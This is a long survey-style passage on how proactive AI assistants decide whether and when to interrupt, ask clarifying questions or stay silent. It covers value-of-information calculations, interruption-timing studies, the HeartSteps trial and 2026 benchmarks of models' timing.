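The record changes only when the user verifiably grants, changes or withdraws a permission. The four appointment changes that the parent accepted in the autumn can therefore raise p, but they don't change the record. Ferreira likewise separates an agent's mandate from its judgement of whether the situation calls for any action. The mandate sets what the agent may do on the user's behalf, and the user can revoke it.

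A strict limit means the assistant will sometimes interrupt a busy person with a question whose answer was obvious. A standing permission avoids this by making the action one of the options the assistant can weigh.

### What silence is worth

An assistant that says nothing on Tuesday evening can still speak on Wednesday, but the worked example treats silence as a final decision. Tang and colleagues account for this by treating the problem as a series of decisions. The assistant can't see what the user wants, whether she needs help or how busy she is, so it keeps probabilities for each and updates them as evidence comes in. Its choices also affect what happens next, since a user it has just interrupted may be less patient the next time.

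At each point, the assistant takes the best thing it is permitted to do other than stay silent, and estimates what that would be worth, including the consequences later on. It then subtracts the value of staying silent for now, which includes the chance to step in later. In symbols:

Δ = max Q(a) − Q(silent)

Q(a) is the value of taking action a now and making the best available choices afterwards, and "max" means the highest such value among the permitted actions. The assistant should step in only if Δ is greater than zero, so it stays silent when stepping in and silence have equal value.

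Suppose that on Tuesday evening the assistant estimates a 0.3 probability that the parent needs help. It has no permission to act, so it can only ask or stay silent. If staying silent meant never mentioning the clash, silence would be worth −3 and asking 0.4, so the assistant should ask. But the parent usually goes through her calendar on Wednesday morning, and by noon the assistant will know whether she has dealt with the problem. It can wait until then and ask only if she hasn't, when asking would be worth 6 minus any loss from the delay.

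If the loss from the delay is 3, because the best free slots may have gone, waiting is worth 0.3 × (6 − 3) = 0.9, which is better than asking on Tuesday. If the loss is 5, waiting is worth only 0.3, and the assistant should ask straight away. So waiting is worthwhile when useful evidence will arrive soon and the delay does little damage.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) used an early version of this calculation to decide when a computer should announce a new email. It compared the harm of interrupting the user with the harm of letting her find the message herself, which depends on how quickly the message loses value and when she would next check her inbox. Suppose a message loses 0.2 points of value a minute and an interruption does 5 points of harm. If she won't check for forty minutes, an alert saves 8 points and is worth sending. If she will check in ten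 minutes, it saves only 2, so the computer should stay silent. Three such messages together would justify a single combined alert if that alert did less than 6 points of harm.

Staying silent can also keep the user willing to listen. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) modelled an AI that can give or withhold advice over many decisions. It can observe the task and the person's decisions, but not how engaged she is or how inclined she is to follow its advice. Its aim is for her to decide correctly over the whole period, so withholding useful advice now can help her more if she would otherwise stop listening. Steyvers and Mayer tested this in a simulation, so the results depend on how well their simplified user resembles a real one.

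An assistant therefore needs more than a good estimate of whether someone needs help to decide whether to step in. If its only idea is a poor one, Δ can be negative even though the need is real. Intervening can rescue a failing attempt, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Tang and colleagues cite research in which a system predicted failures well but still lowered the success rate when it intervened.

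### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the parent has told her assistant to sort out the clash, but not which appointment to keep. The assistant is 80 per cent sure she would rather move the dentist. If a correct guess is worth 10 and a wrong one −12, acting on the guess is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. If it asks and she answers, it will always get the right result, worth 10. Her answer therefore adds 4.4, so if the interruption takes away 2, the assistant should ask.

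At 95 per cent confidence, acting on the guess is worth 8.9. The answer would add only 1.1, which is no longer enough to justify asking. But if a wrong guess loses 40, because nobody can get the lost slot back, the answer adds 2.5 and the assistant should ask again. The decision to ask therefore depends on how much a wrong guess would lose as well as on the assistant's confidence.

Tang and colleagues write the general condition like this:

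average value after the answer − value without asking − cost of the question > 0

The average includes each answer the user might give, weighted by its probability. A question can't meet this condition if no possible answer would change what the assistant does next. Asking the parent whether she finds dental appointments stressful might tell the assistant something about her, but not which appointment to move. An answer can also be valuable because it grants permission. An assistant that is certain the parent would agree to Friday learns nothing about her wishes when she says yes, but it can now act. Tang and colleagues add that a question may be valuable in itself, for example as a courtesy.

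*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into REVOIR, a method for language models. The model lists several guesses about what the user means and gives each one a weight. It then predicts how the user would answer a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its work. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of asking.

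In one test, an assistant in a simulated household had to prepare meals for people with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model that other researchers trained specially for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

A second test used ambiguous factual questions. In one version, the simulated users could correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR then asked less and relied more on corrections, and it was the only method in that comparison that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This is sensible when fixing a mistake takes one more message, but if the assistant has already cancelled an appointment, the correction may come too late.

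General reasoning models didn't weigh their questions in this way. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its own interpretation of the request. These tests used simulated users, who always reply and don't get tired of questions, although the researchers also tried a less attentive simulated user.

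Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Value of Information*. It weighs the expected gain from asking a question against the mental effort of answering it. They present it as an alternative to confidence thresholds that a developer has to adjust for every task.

### Where do the numbers come from?

All these calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows. The parent can't say whether to subtract 2 points or 4 for a needless question. The problem remains even in programming, where time saved seems easy to measure. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) defines the value of a code suggestion as its effect on how long the code takes to write, but says that computing this is "difficult and not currently feasible".

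Whoever chooses the numbers can also bias the result. If a provider quietly added one point for every conversation its assistant starts, the threshold for asking in the worked example would fall from 0.11 to 0.06. Tang and colleagues caution against automatically treating engagement or trust as something to maximise.

People can choose a threshold without naming any utilities, as LookOut's users could. They can then work backwards from the threshold to the utilities it implies. Suppose someone wants the assistant to be 90 per cent sure that she wants an action before it acts rather than asks. This implies that, compared with asking, an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. If that ratio seems too high to her, she can lower the threshold.

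Another reply is that rough numbers may be good enough. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) tested a trigger that made suggestions whenever it estimated a probability of at least 0.5. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the test results raised the average F1 score by at most 1.5 points out of 100. F1 rewards a system both for catching the moments when help is wanted and for staying silent at other times. It doesn't measure how serious each mistake is, so this result is more reassuring for suggestions than for actions that are hard to undo.

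The probabilities may be a bigger problem than the utilities. When a well-calibrated system gives a probability of 70 per cent, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. The trigger in that study was overconfident, and the correction lowers an estimate of 90 per cent to about 66 per cent. In the worked example, an assistant would move the appointment at 90 per cent but ask at 66 per cent.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that a careful rule can do worse than a crude one if the probabilities are poor. Their system estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept it. It speaks if

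P(accept) ≥ F / (F + P(need) × M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a chance to help. If the two costs are equal, the system must be 53 per cent sure that she would accept when the probability of need is 0.9, but 83 per cent sure when it is only 0.2. Using a model whose probabilities they hadn't calibrated, Fu and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The fixed threshold scored 80.7 on F1 and their own rule 70.3. A third rule, which set the threshold from the costs alone, scored only 46.8. They report that their rule came out ahead once they had trained and calibrated the model. So a developer who can't get reliable probabilities may do better with a simple threshold, at least for suggestions that are easy to ignore.

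### Acceptance is a poor substitute for benefit

Because benefit is hard to measure, many systems learn from whether people accept their help. This is useful for removing obvious nuisances. *When to Show a Suggestion?* describes models trained to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. It calculates that a tool could hide a quarter of its suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 95 per cent of those.

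But a programmer may accept a suggestion and then spend ten minutes fixing it. The parent may hurriedly tap "yes" to Friday at ten, then later remember that she can't leave work that day. Tang and colleagues note that a system can also raise its acceptance rate by approaching people who tend to agree or by presenting choices persuasively. An assistant that learns only from acceptance may therefore get better at winning agreement without becoming more helpful.

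Fu and colleagues show how much can depend on estimating need separately from acceptance. Their system's false-alarm rate was 62.5 per cent when it used only the predicted probability of acceptance, and 22.9 per cent when it also used an estimate of need. They explain that people often accept a helpful suggestion even when it comes at a bad time. However, they had three language models vote on whether each moment called for help and whether the user would accept it, instead of observing whether people did. The votes agreed with the consensus of human volunteers in 89 per cent of a sample of 229 events, so they are a fair substitute for an outside observer's opinion, but not for what the user would have said a week later.

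A better measure would include what happens after the user says yes. Tang and colleagues recommend recording corrections and reversals separately from acceptance, along with how long people take to resume what they were doing. If the parent accepts the Friday slot and cancels it an hour later, the assistant should count that as a mistake.

### What a silent assistant can't learn

When an assistant makes a bad suggestion, the user can reject it, and the assistant can learn from the rejection. When it stays silent, it usually gets no response, so it can't tell whether the user wanted help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a parent doesn't want help with her calendar, it will stop offering, and she will have no offers to accept that could correct the error.

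LookOut partly addressed this by watching what the user did with each message, even when it hadn't offered to help. If the user opened the calendar by hand soon after reading an email, LookOut saved the message as relevant to scheduling and could use it in later training. This works only when people eventually do the job themselves, so it would miss someone who overpays for insurance for years because nobody mentioned a cheaper policy.

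The more general answer is to experiment. When speaking and staying silent both seem reasonable, the assistant can choose between them at random, and researchers can compare the results. Health apps already do this. An exercise app, for instance, can randomly send or withhold a suggestion to take a walk, then count the steps that follow. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of research on the timing of interventions, points out that general assistants have no equivalent of the step count. Researchers haven't agreed on an outcome that shows whether a reminder about a dental appointment helped, so they have no shared target to train against.

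Once researchers have an outcome to measure, random choices also let them estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose the assistant spoke in 10 per cent of these uncertain moments. To estimate what would happen if it always spoke, researchers can count each of those cases ten times, so that they also stand in for the moments when it stayed silent. This method, called propensity weighting, requires the assistant to log the probability of each choice it made.

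The method quickly becomes unreliable when one decision affects the next, because the weights multiply. A run of three such moments in which the assistant spoke every time would count a thousand times, so a few unusual cases could determine the whole estimate. Randomising is acceptable only where neither choice could do serious harm, which rules out withholding an urgent warning or cancelling an appointment to see what happens. And if the assistant always stays silent in a certain kind of situation, no weighting can show what would have happened if it had spoken.

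## Why now: what makes a moment right or wrong?

An assistant can be right to tell the parent about the clash and still choose a bad moment to do it. If the message reaches her halfway through a meeting, she may ask "why now?" because it made her lose track of what a colleague was saying, or because she can't see why the assistant wrote on Wednesday morning and not the evening before. These are separate problems, since a message that arrives just as she closes her laptop could suit her and still seem arbitrary. If the message did interrupt her meeting, a clear explanation of the timing wouldn't help her recover what she missed.

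### Waiting for a breakpoint

Most research on good moments to step in concerns breakpoints, the natural boundaries between two pieces of activity. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes, with examples from programming. Leaving the code to use a media player is a coarse breakpoint, moving from one source file to another in the same project is a medium one, and going from editing code to testing it is a fine one. The theory behind breakpoints, which the psychologists Miyata and Norman proposed in 1986, is that people briefly have more spare mental capacity between finishing one thing and starting the next.

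In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested predictions of the best and worst moments to interrupt someone working at a computer. They first showed 25 people videos of computer tasks and asked them to mark where each step ended. The predicted best moments were the boundaries most of them agreed on, and the predicted worst were in the middle of a step. Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised news clips and looked up publications. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and sent a full-screen news item at a predicted best, predicted worst or random moment. The student had to choose a headline for it. Each student also did some tasks without interruption.

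The students were 56 per cent more annoyed at the worst moments than at the best, and they rated the software as less respectful of their work. At random moments they were 43 per cent more annoyed than at the best ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, ran a larger experiment with 50 people. The main tasks took about half a minute each and included adding four numbers and answering questions about a short text. Half of the participants got a side task, such as choosing a headline, about halfway through a main task, while the other half got the same side tasks just after finishing one. Those interrupted midway made about twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 per cent more annoyance, depending on the task. Their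 anxiety also rose nearly twice as much over the session.

The two groups didn't differ in how long they took, but people in the group interrupted midway took 3 to 27 per cent longer on tasks with an interruption than on tasks without one.

The errors followed a different pattern, with people in that group making as many on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan attribute this to people keeping some attention in reserve because they expected an interruption. If so, an assistant that might speak at any moment does some harm even while it is silent, and it could reduce that harm by speaking only at times its user can predict.

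A breakpoint also doesn't free people's attention completely. Even when a side task came between main tasks, participants found it more annoying after a hard main task than after an easy one, and one participant wanted a break first. So the parent might prefer to hear about the dentist a few minutes after a difficult meeting rather than as soon as it ends.

Whether a moment is right also depends on what the message is about and how far the person has got with their task. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) found that people took longer to deal with and recover from messages unrelated to their current task than related ones. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people searching for something were more likely to forget what they were looking for if a message arrived early in the search. So if the parent opens her calendar to plan Thursday, the assistant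 has good reason to mention the clash straight away, even though she is in the middle of something.

### From the laboratory to real phones

An experimenter who knows the task can spot a breakpoint easily, but an assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Oasis, an early system for desktop computers, did this by monitoring the user's activity. An email program could use it to hold a notification until the next fine, medium or coarse breakpoint.

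*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, reports that Iqbal and Bailey's statistical models predicted the different types of breakpoint with an average accuracy of 69 to 87 per cent. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), the two researchers tried such models on unfamiliar tasks and found that they detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the types apart. Even so, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. The most suitable type of breakpoint depended on the notification's content.

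The largest test was a 21-day trial in the Yahoo! JAPAN app for Android phones, with more than 680,000 users, described by Tsubouchi and Okoshi (2017) in *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild*. The app held notifications until the phone detected a breakpoint. The average delay was four minutes, and people's response time fell by about half. This is strong evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, at least for messages that can wait four minutes. A quick response suggests that people were free to look, but it doesn't show that the message helped them.

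Someone who is using their phone may not be available for a message, so the simpler rule of sending one whenever the phone is in use can backfire. *Not So Timely* (2025), a study of data from a large Chinese notification service, found that notifications sent just as people turned on their screens reduced their daily use of the app. One plausible reason is that people usually pick up a phone to do something, and a message at that instant gets in the way. Daily use is the company's measure of success, however, and not necessarily the user's.

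### What would have happened without the message?

None of these studies shows whether a message changed what people did afterwards. If an exercise app suggests a walk at lunchtime and its users then take 300 steps, they might have walked to a café anyway. Developers of health apps can test for this by randomly withholding some suggestions.

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to be more active, did this in a micro-randomised trial, so called because chance decides each separate prompt. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues published the results in 2019. For six weeks, 44 adults used the app, which worked as follows:

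1. Each person chose five times of day when a suggestion might be useful. Each of these times was a decision point, so the app could make up to 210 decisions per person over the six weeks.
2. At each decision point, the app checked whether it could safely and sensibly send anything. If the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving, for example, it sent nothing and left that moment out of the comparison.
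3. If the person was available, the app chose at random. It sent nothing with a probability of 40 per cent, a suggestion to walk with a probability of 30 per cent, and a suggestion to interrupt a long spell of sitting with a probability of 30 per cent.
4. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next thirty minutes, whether or not the app had sent anything.
5. The researchers compared the step counts after suggestions with those after silence. Since chance had made the choice, the moments of silence showed roughly what would have happened without a suggestion.
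6. They then checked whether the difference changed over the six weeks.

People took about 253 steps in the half-hour after no suggestion was sent and about 35 more after one was, an increase of 14 per cent that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps on average. Suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect on step counts, which isn't surprising, since people can follow them by standing up and stretching without walking.

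The effect was much larger at the start of the study, when a suggestion of either kind added about 167 steps and a suggestion to walk added about 271, more than doubling the usual count. Both effects shrank over the following weeks. People may have got used to the messages, grown tired of them, or already acted on the ideas that suited them. The trial can't fully separate these explanations, but it shows that a moment that works in the first week may not work in the sixth. A short test of a new assistant could therefore make its timing look better than it is.

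The thirty-minute count also can't show whether someone who walks at lunchtime because of a suggestion then skips a walk in the evening. The result also depends on how often the app sends suggestions, because the fifth message of the day might have had more effect without the first four. The trial measures the effect of adding one suggestion to a particular routine of suggestions, so doubling their number might not double the extra steps.

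### Early, when help is worth most, or late, when the need is clear

Help saves the most time when it comes soon after someone gets stuck, but that is also when the signs are least clear. A programmer who hasn't typed for ten seconds may be stuck or may be thinking. After five minutes, the assistant can be fairly sure she is stuck, but she has already wasted those five minutes.

A made-up example shows how the two considerations balance. Suppose a programmer pauses 100 times. In 20 of those pauses she is stuck and will lose 12 minutes each time if nobody helps. In the other 80 she is thinking and will carry on by herself, mostly within a minute. Help gets her unstuck at once, while a needless interruption wastes 2 minutes.

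| The assistant steps in | Still stuck | Still thinking | Minutes saved | Minutes wasted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 | 80 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| After 1 minute | 20 | 20 | 220 | 40 | 180 |
| After 5 minutes | 20 | 2 | 140 | 4 | 136 |

The best choice here is to wait one minute, even though the assistant is then right only half the time. Waiting five minutes would make it right nine times out of ten but save less time overall. A developer who judges timing only by the share of correct interruptions would choose five minutes and make the assistant less useful.

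The answer changes if a needless interruption does less harm. Suppose the assistant shows a small icon at the edge of the screen that wastes only 12 seconds when the programmer doesn't need it. Stepping in at once then gains 224 minutes and waiting one minute gains 216, so the assistant should show the icon immediately. This optimistically assumes that she notices the icon whenever she is stuck. Still, an assistant can reasonably offer help earlier if people can easily ignore the offer, which is one reason an unobtrusive visual cue allows more freedom over timing than a voice does.

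In the 2025 paper *Need Help? Designing Proactive AI Assistants for Programming*, Valerie Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chat assistant. People got more done with the versions that offered suggestions unasked than with one that waited for questions. But they liked the assistant much less when it made suggestions more often, so being useful on average didn't make up for bad timing.

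In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers try three versions of an assistant. One answered only when asked, and another also stepped in by itself. The third stepped in and showed where in the code it was working and what it was responding to. The programmers worked more efficiently when the assistant stepped in, but it also disrupted their work. The extra information in the third version reduced the disruption, but the study changed several features of the display together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

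Neither study used the HeartSteps method of randomly deciding at each moment whether to intervene. They can therefore compare whole assistants, but they offer much less evidence about whether a particular pause was a good time to speak.

### When people set the timing rules

One way to avoid guessing the right moment is to let users define it. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent a week writing with AI "partners" they had set up themselves. One partner might supply evidence for claims, while another looked for objections.

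Each partner had two timing settings. The first determined which events would prompt the system to consider stepping in: a five-second pause, the end of a sentence, or the selection of a piece of text. People could choose more than one event and change the waiting times. The second was a condition written in plain words. For example, one partner was set to make language more formal when the writer's language was too casual, and another to suggest a character's thoughts when it would be helpful to know what the protagonist was thinking.

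When one of the events occurred, a language model read the draft, the writer's goal for the session and the last 15 seconds of typing. It then chose at most two partners whose conditions seemed to fit, or none. Each chosen partner appeared as a small tag beside the text. The tag opened to show a suggestion if the writer clicked it, and faded after 15 seconds if she kept typing.

People mostly set the events broadly, switching on all three for 31 of the 54 partners they created, and used the written condition to be specific. Zhang and colleagues say the system used the events to determine when to look and the conditions to determine what to look for. This division is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the model. A writer who asks for help "when it would be helpful" hasn't really set a timing rule, because the model still has to work out when that is.

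The partners stepped in 1,100 times, and the writers ignored 58 per cent of the tags. The share depended on the event:

| Event | Times a partner stepped in | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% |

Participants said a pause could mean they were stuck, or that they were concentrating and knew exactly what came next, which fits the high figure for pauses. Selecting a passage is a clearer signal because it shows what the writer is thinking about. But she may also select text because she already wants to change it, in which case help is easier to offer but there is less need for the assistant to step in unasked.

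One participant also recalled a moment when the rules should have brought in a partner but didn't. Others got suggestions at permitted moments, but the suggestions didn't match what they were trying to do. In interviews, people judged timing more by whether a suggestion fitted their intention at that moment than by whether it followed the right event. A timer can't take intention into account, and a written condition can do so only if the model interprets the draft well enough.

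An ignored tag isn't necessarily a mistake, since ignoring it took almost no effort. Participants rated the timing 7.85 out of 10 on average, and they became more satisfied over the week. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the partners improved anyone's writing. Given the HeartSteps results, one week also seems too short to tell whether people would still welcome the tags a month later.

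Setting rules in advance takes work, too. Participants enabled 35 of the 54 partners in only one writing session each, often because they had designed those partners for a particular piece. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could detect when someone keeps ignoring a partner and propose a narrower rule. Such a proposal would suit the parent, who is unlikely to write a rule about clashes between schools and dentists but could answer a question such as "Should I hold messages like this until your meetings are over?"

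### Can the user see why the assistant chose this moment?

Someone who gets an unexpected message needs to know whether to deal with it now. A useful explanation of the timing should therefore contain three things:

- **The trigger:** what changed and caused the assistant to write.
- **The evidence:** which facts it relied on and what it is unsure about.
- **The cost of delay:** what the user would lose by leaving the matter until later.

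A good message to the parent on Tuesday evening would be: "The school has just moved your meeting to Thursday at four, which clashes with the dentist at half past three. I can't tell whether you've already arranged something. The clinic charges for changes after noon tomorrow." She can check every part, correct the assistant if it has missed something, and see that she has until noon on Wednesday.

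A bad message would be "Based on your recent activity, now is a great time to review your Thursday." The same wording could accompany any message at any hour. It leaves out what happened, what the assistant looked at, and why she should act tonight.

She most needs to know what she would lose by waiting, but this is also the easiest part of the explanation to misuse. "Only one slot left" will make many people decide quickly, whether or not it is true. An honest explanation should give the actual deadline and its source, or admit that there isn't one. If the assistant chose the moment simply because her meeting had ended, it could write "This can wait until Friday."

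The explanation also has to give the real reason. A language model can write a plausible sentence about urgency even if the message went out because a timer expired. A safer design would record the trigger when the system makes its decision and take the facts in the explanation from that record, though the model could still write the wording.

Explaining the evidence an assistant uses also shows people how closely it monitors them. An accurate explanation such as "You stopped typing for five seconds" may make a writer uncomfortable. Zhang and colleagues warn that drafts and typing records can expose sensitive content and a person's distinctive habits. Discomfort isn't a good reason to hide the evidence. If people object once they know what the assistant uses, its designers should probably collect less.

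There is little research on whether such explanations help. In the writing study, each suggestion began with a sentence about what the writer seemed to be doing, such as moving from general principles to concrete examples. One participant said this gave him confidence that the suggestion would be relevant. Another found it unnecessary because she knew what she was writing and only wanted to know what might come next. These sentences showed that the partner had understood the draft, but not why the suggestion had appeared at that moment or what the writer would lose by waiting. Every suggestion included such a sentence, so the study couldn't compare writers' reactions with and without one.

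Pu and colleagues come closer because they compared versions of an assistant that revealed more or less about its work. But their third version added several cues at once, and none of them was a separate explanation of timing. No published experiment seems to directly compare the same message, at the same moment, with and without an explanation of its timing. Researchers could run one with the HeartSteps method by adding the explanation at random. They would need to measure whether people made better decisions about when to respond, since even a wrong explanation may make people trust an assistant more.

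### When a message goes out of date

An assistant that waits for a better moment risks acting on facts that have since changed. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that she has an important interview the next day. The assistant schedules a good-luck message for the morning, but she then writes that the interview has been cancelled. A system that treats the message as an ordinary scheduled task will still send it.

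Yang proposes a queue of pending messages in which the system can keep, change, postpone or cancel each one separately when something new happens. The system must also check each message against the latest information just before sending it. For matters further in the future, it can schedule a new decision instead of a finished message. The next morning, for example, the assistant would decide whether to write and, if so, what to say.

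Very short delays can cause the same problem. A user may send a correction while the model is still working on its reply to an earlier message. In Yang's design, the system checks whether its information is still current before it commits to a plan. In the writing study, a partner took about eight seconds to produce a suggestion, long enough for the writer to finish the sentence being addressed. Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking again, shortly before delivering a suggestion, whether the writer still needs it.

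Some messages also become useless if they wait too long. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* studies policies that hold an alert while the user is busy, but only up to a time limit. The limit lets a system wait for a breakpoint without allowing a long meeting to delay an urgent message indefinitely.

The parent's assistant could combine these methods. Suppose it decides at nine on Wednesday to tell her about the clash, but she is in a meeting until eleven, and the clinic charges for changes after noon. It should hold the message until the meeting ends. If she moves the appointment herself during a coffee break at ten, it should withdraw the message. If someone else takes the Friday slot, it should remove that suggestion from the message and look for another slot. If the meeting overruns, it should interrupt her shortly before noon, while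 she can still avoid the fee.

A notification can sit unread on a locked phone for hours, and by the time the parent sees "Friday at ten is free", the slot may be gone. If it is, the assistant should update or remove the notification where the phone allows it. It should also check the slot again before acting on her "yes". If she has already read the message, the assistant should send a correction, because deleting the message would confuse her.

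Yang also wants users to be able to inspect pending messages, see the reasons for them and cancel planned contact. The list of pending messages should probably also show those the assistant has withdrawn, since a user can't otherwise tell whether it dropped a warning for a good reason. If the parent's assistant wrongly concluded that she had already dealt with the clash, she could notice the mistake there.

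An optional part of Yang's design makes good timing harder by letting developers limit how long the assistant may stay silent. Once the limit has passed, the assistant must start a conversation as soon as the user's permissions, quiet hours and message limits allow. This may suit an AI companion whose user wants regular contact, but a calendar assistant would send messages when it had nothing to report, only because it had been quiet for too long.

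## Can current models tell when to step in?

Current models are better at recognising what would help someone than at judging when to offer it. In tests published in 2026, models often found the useful suggestion, but they also made many useless ones or offered help before people wanted it.

### How a timing test works

Researchers test models on recordings of people's activity, which may consist of screenshots, video, speech or text. In a realistic recording, the person needs no help most of the time. Labellers mark the intervals when help would be welcome. The researchers then show the recording piece by piece, so that the model can't see what comes next, and at each point it either stays silent or steps in.

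Suppose a recording covers the parent's Tuesday and Wednesday. The interval for the clash opens when the school's email arrives on Tuesday evening and closes at noon on Wednesday, when the clinic starts charging for changes. Warning her about a clash that doesn't exist is a false alarm, while never mentioning the dentist is a missed opportunity. A warning at ten to twelve on Wednesday is a late response, because it falls inside the interval but leaves her only ten minutes to act. A warning after noon would not count. Tang and colleagues recommend matching each interval to at most one intervention, so further reminders about the same clash would count against the assistant.

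Some tests instead accept any response within a fixed time of a reference answer. *FLUID* (2026), a paper on guiding people through tasks, argues that such a window can open before help is possible or close while help is still useful. Its own windows open at the first sign of need, or once the user has finished speaking, and close when help would no longer be useful. It also grades responses by their timing within the window.

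The score depends heavily on where the labels come from. In *Jarvis* (2026), a test of a speech agent in group discussions, one participant deliberately introduced errors from a prepared sheet, so the researchers knew when the agent had something to correct. They measured its delay in conversational turns and counted anything beyond five as late. ProAgentBench uses a month of computer logs and labels people as needing help when they turned to a language model. Tang and colleagues caution that this is only a stand-in for need. This method would miss the parent's clash, because she hadn't noticed the problem and so never asked about it.

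### Why accuracy is misleading

If help is needed at only 2 moments in 100, an assistant that never speaks is 98 per cent accurate but useless. The table compares it with two assistants that do speak. Precision is the share of interventions that were useful, recall is the share of opportunities to help that the assistant caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Assistant | Times it speaks | Useful | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
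|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 98% | – | 0% | – |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 99% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Eager | 6 | 2 | 96% | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |

Although the eager assistant has the lowest accuracy, it is the only one that caught both opportunities to help. The cautious assistant has a higher F1 score, but few people would consider it better if the opportunity it missed was a gas leak.

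Tang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how rare the opportunities are and how many false alarms the assistant produces per hour. If each of the 100 moments lasts a minute, the eager assistant produces 2.4 false alarms an hour, or about 38 in a sixteen-hour day.

Early tests left out much of this difficulty. ProactiveBench, by Lu and colleagues, has 6,790 artificial events for training and 233 real ones for testing. In each event, the model should either help or stay silent. The scoring also relies on a model that predicts whether a user would accept the help. Fu and colleagues report that on this test PRISM, their system for deciding when to step in, produced 22.78 per cent fewer false alarms than strong alternatives and raised F1 by 20.14 per cent. But because the events are separate, the test gives little indication of how often an assistant would interrupt someone over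 a whole day.

### Suggestions nobody needs

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell from a stream of screenshots what someone will want to do next. The researchers collected 100 recordings from phones and computers, with about 32 screenshots each, and paired every recording with three user profiles. In a typical case, a person switches between chatting with a friend about a weekend meal and reading course material. The assistant should suggest booking the restaurant, adding the meal to the calendar and summarising the reading. The researchers also inserted screenshots of aimless browsing. Some recordings contain only these, and for them the assistant should suggest nothing.

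Three people labelled each recording, and the researchers kept the suggestions that at least two of them had made. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then judged whether a tested model's suggestions meant the same thing. The final score multiplies F1, on the recordings that called for a suggestion, by a measure of restraint on those that didn't:

restraint = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n))

Here n is the average number of needless suggestions per recording. One needless suggestion per recording lowers restraint from 1 to 0.59.

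In March 2026 the best model, ByteDance's Seed-1.8, had a final score of 28.05 out of 100, while people scored 90.35. Most of the difference came from false alarms. In the simplest set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 83 per cent of the labelled suggestions, close to the 90 per cent that people found, but only 32 per cent of its own suggestions were right. Judging by its restraint score, it made about eight suggestions for each recording that called for none, whereas people made about one for every 25 such recordings.

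GPT-5.2's precision rose to 51 per cent when the researchers had it keep a list of open tasks, delete abandoned ones and mark which screens were irrelevant. It rose to 92 per cent when they also removed the aimless browsing from the recordings. So the model could usually interpret purposeful activity, but it also treated aimless browsing as purposeful.

The comparison slightly favors people, who took 15 to 20 times as long as the models. The labels also came from people, so the human score partly measures how well people agree with one another. PIRA-Bench doesn't score the timing of suggestions either, so a model could do well on it and still tell someone about the restaurant during an exam.

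### Good suggestions that come too early

Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, tested a narrower skill, noticing when someone had finished one step of a task and was ready for the next. They used recordings of people in mixed-reality headsets binding notebooks, making badges and mixing drinks. The assistant in the recordings had waited for people to say they were done. Two of the researchers marked the periods when everything was in the right state for the next step, and a model was correct if its first "yes" fell within one of them. The marking was strict, so a step never counted as finished if someone mixed the right drink in the wrong kind of shaker.

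Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on accuracy. When it watched video and judged once a second whether the step was complete, it gave the right answer 82.6 per cent of the time. Yet on 47.9 per cent of the 1,179 steps it would have moved on at the wrong moment. Both figures can be true because a single mistaken "yes" is enough to spoil a step. If a model wrongly says "yes" in only 2 per cent of its checks, and the person needs 30 seconds, it has a 45 per cent chance of interrupting too soon. (This assumes that the errors are independent, which is a simplification.)

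The same model made far fewer mistakes when it first estimated how long a step would take and checked again after that time. It wrongly moved on in 11.0 per cent of steps and saved 31.9 per cent of the waiting time that a perfect assistant could have saved. GPT-5.4, which looked at single images, saved about as much time but was wrong on 20.4 per cent of steps.

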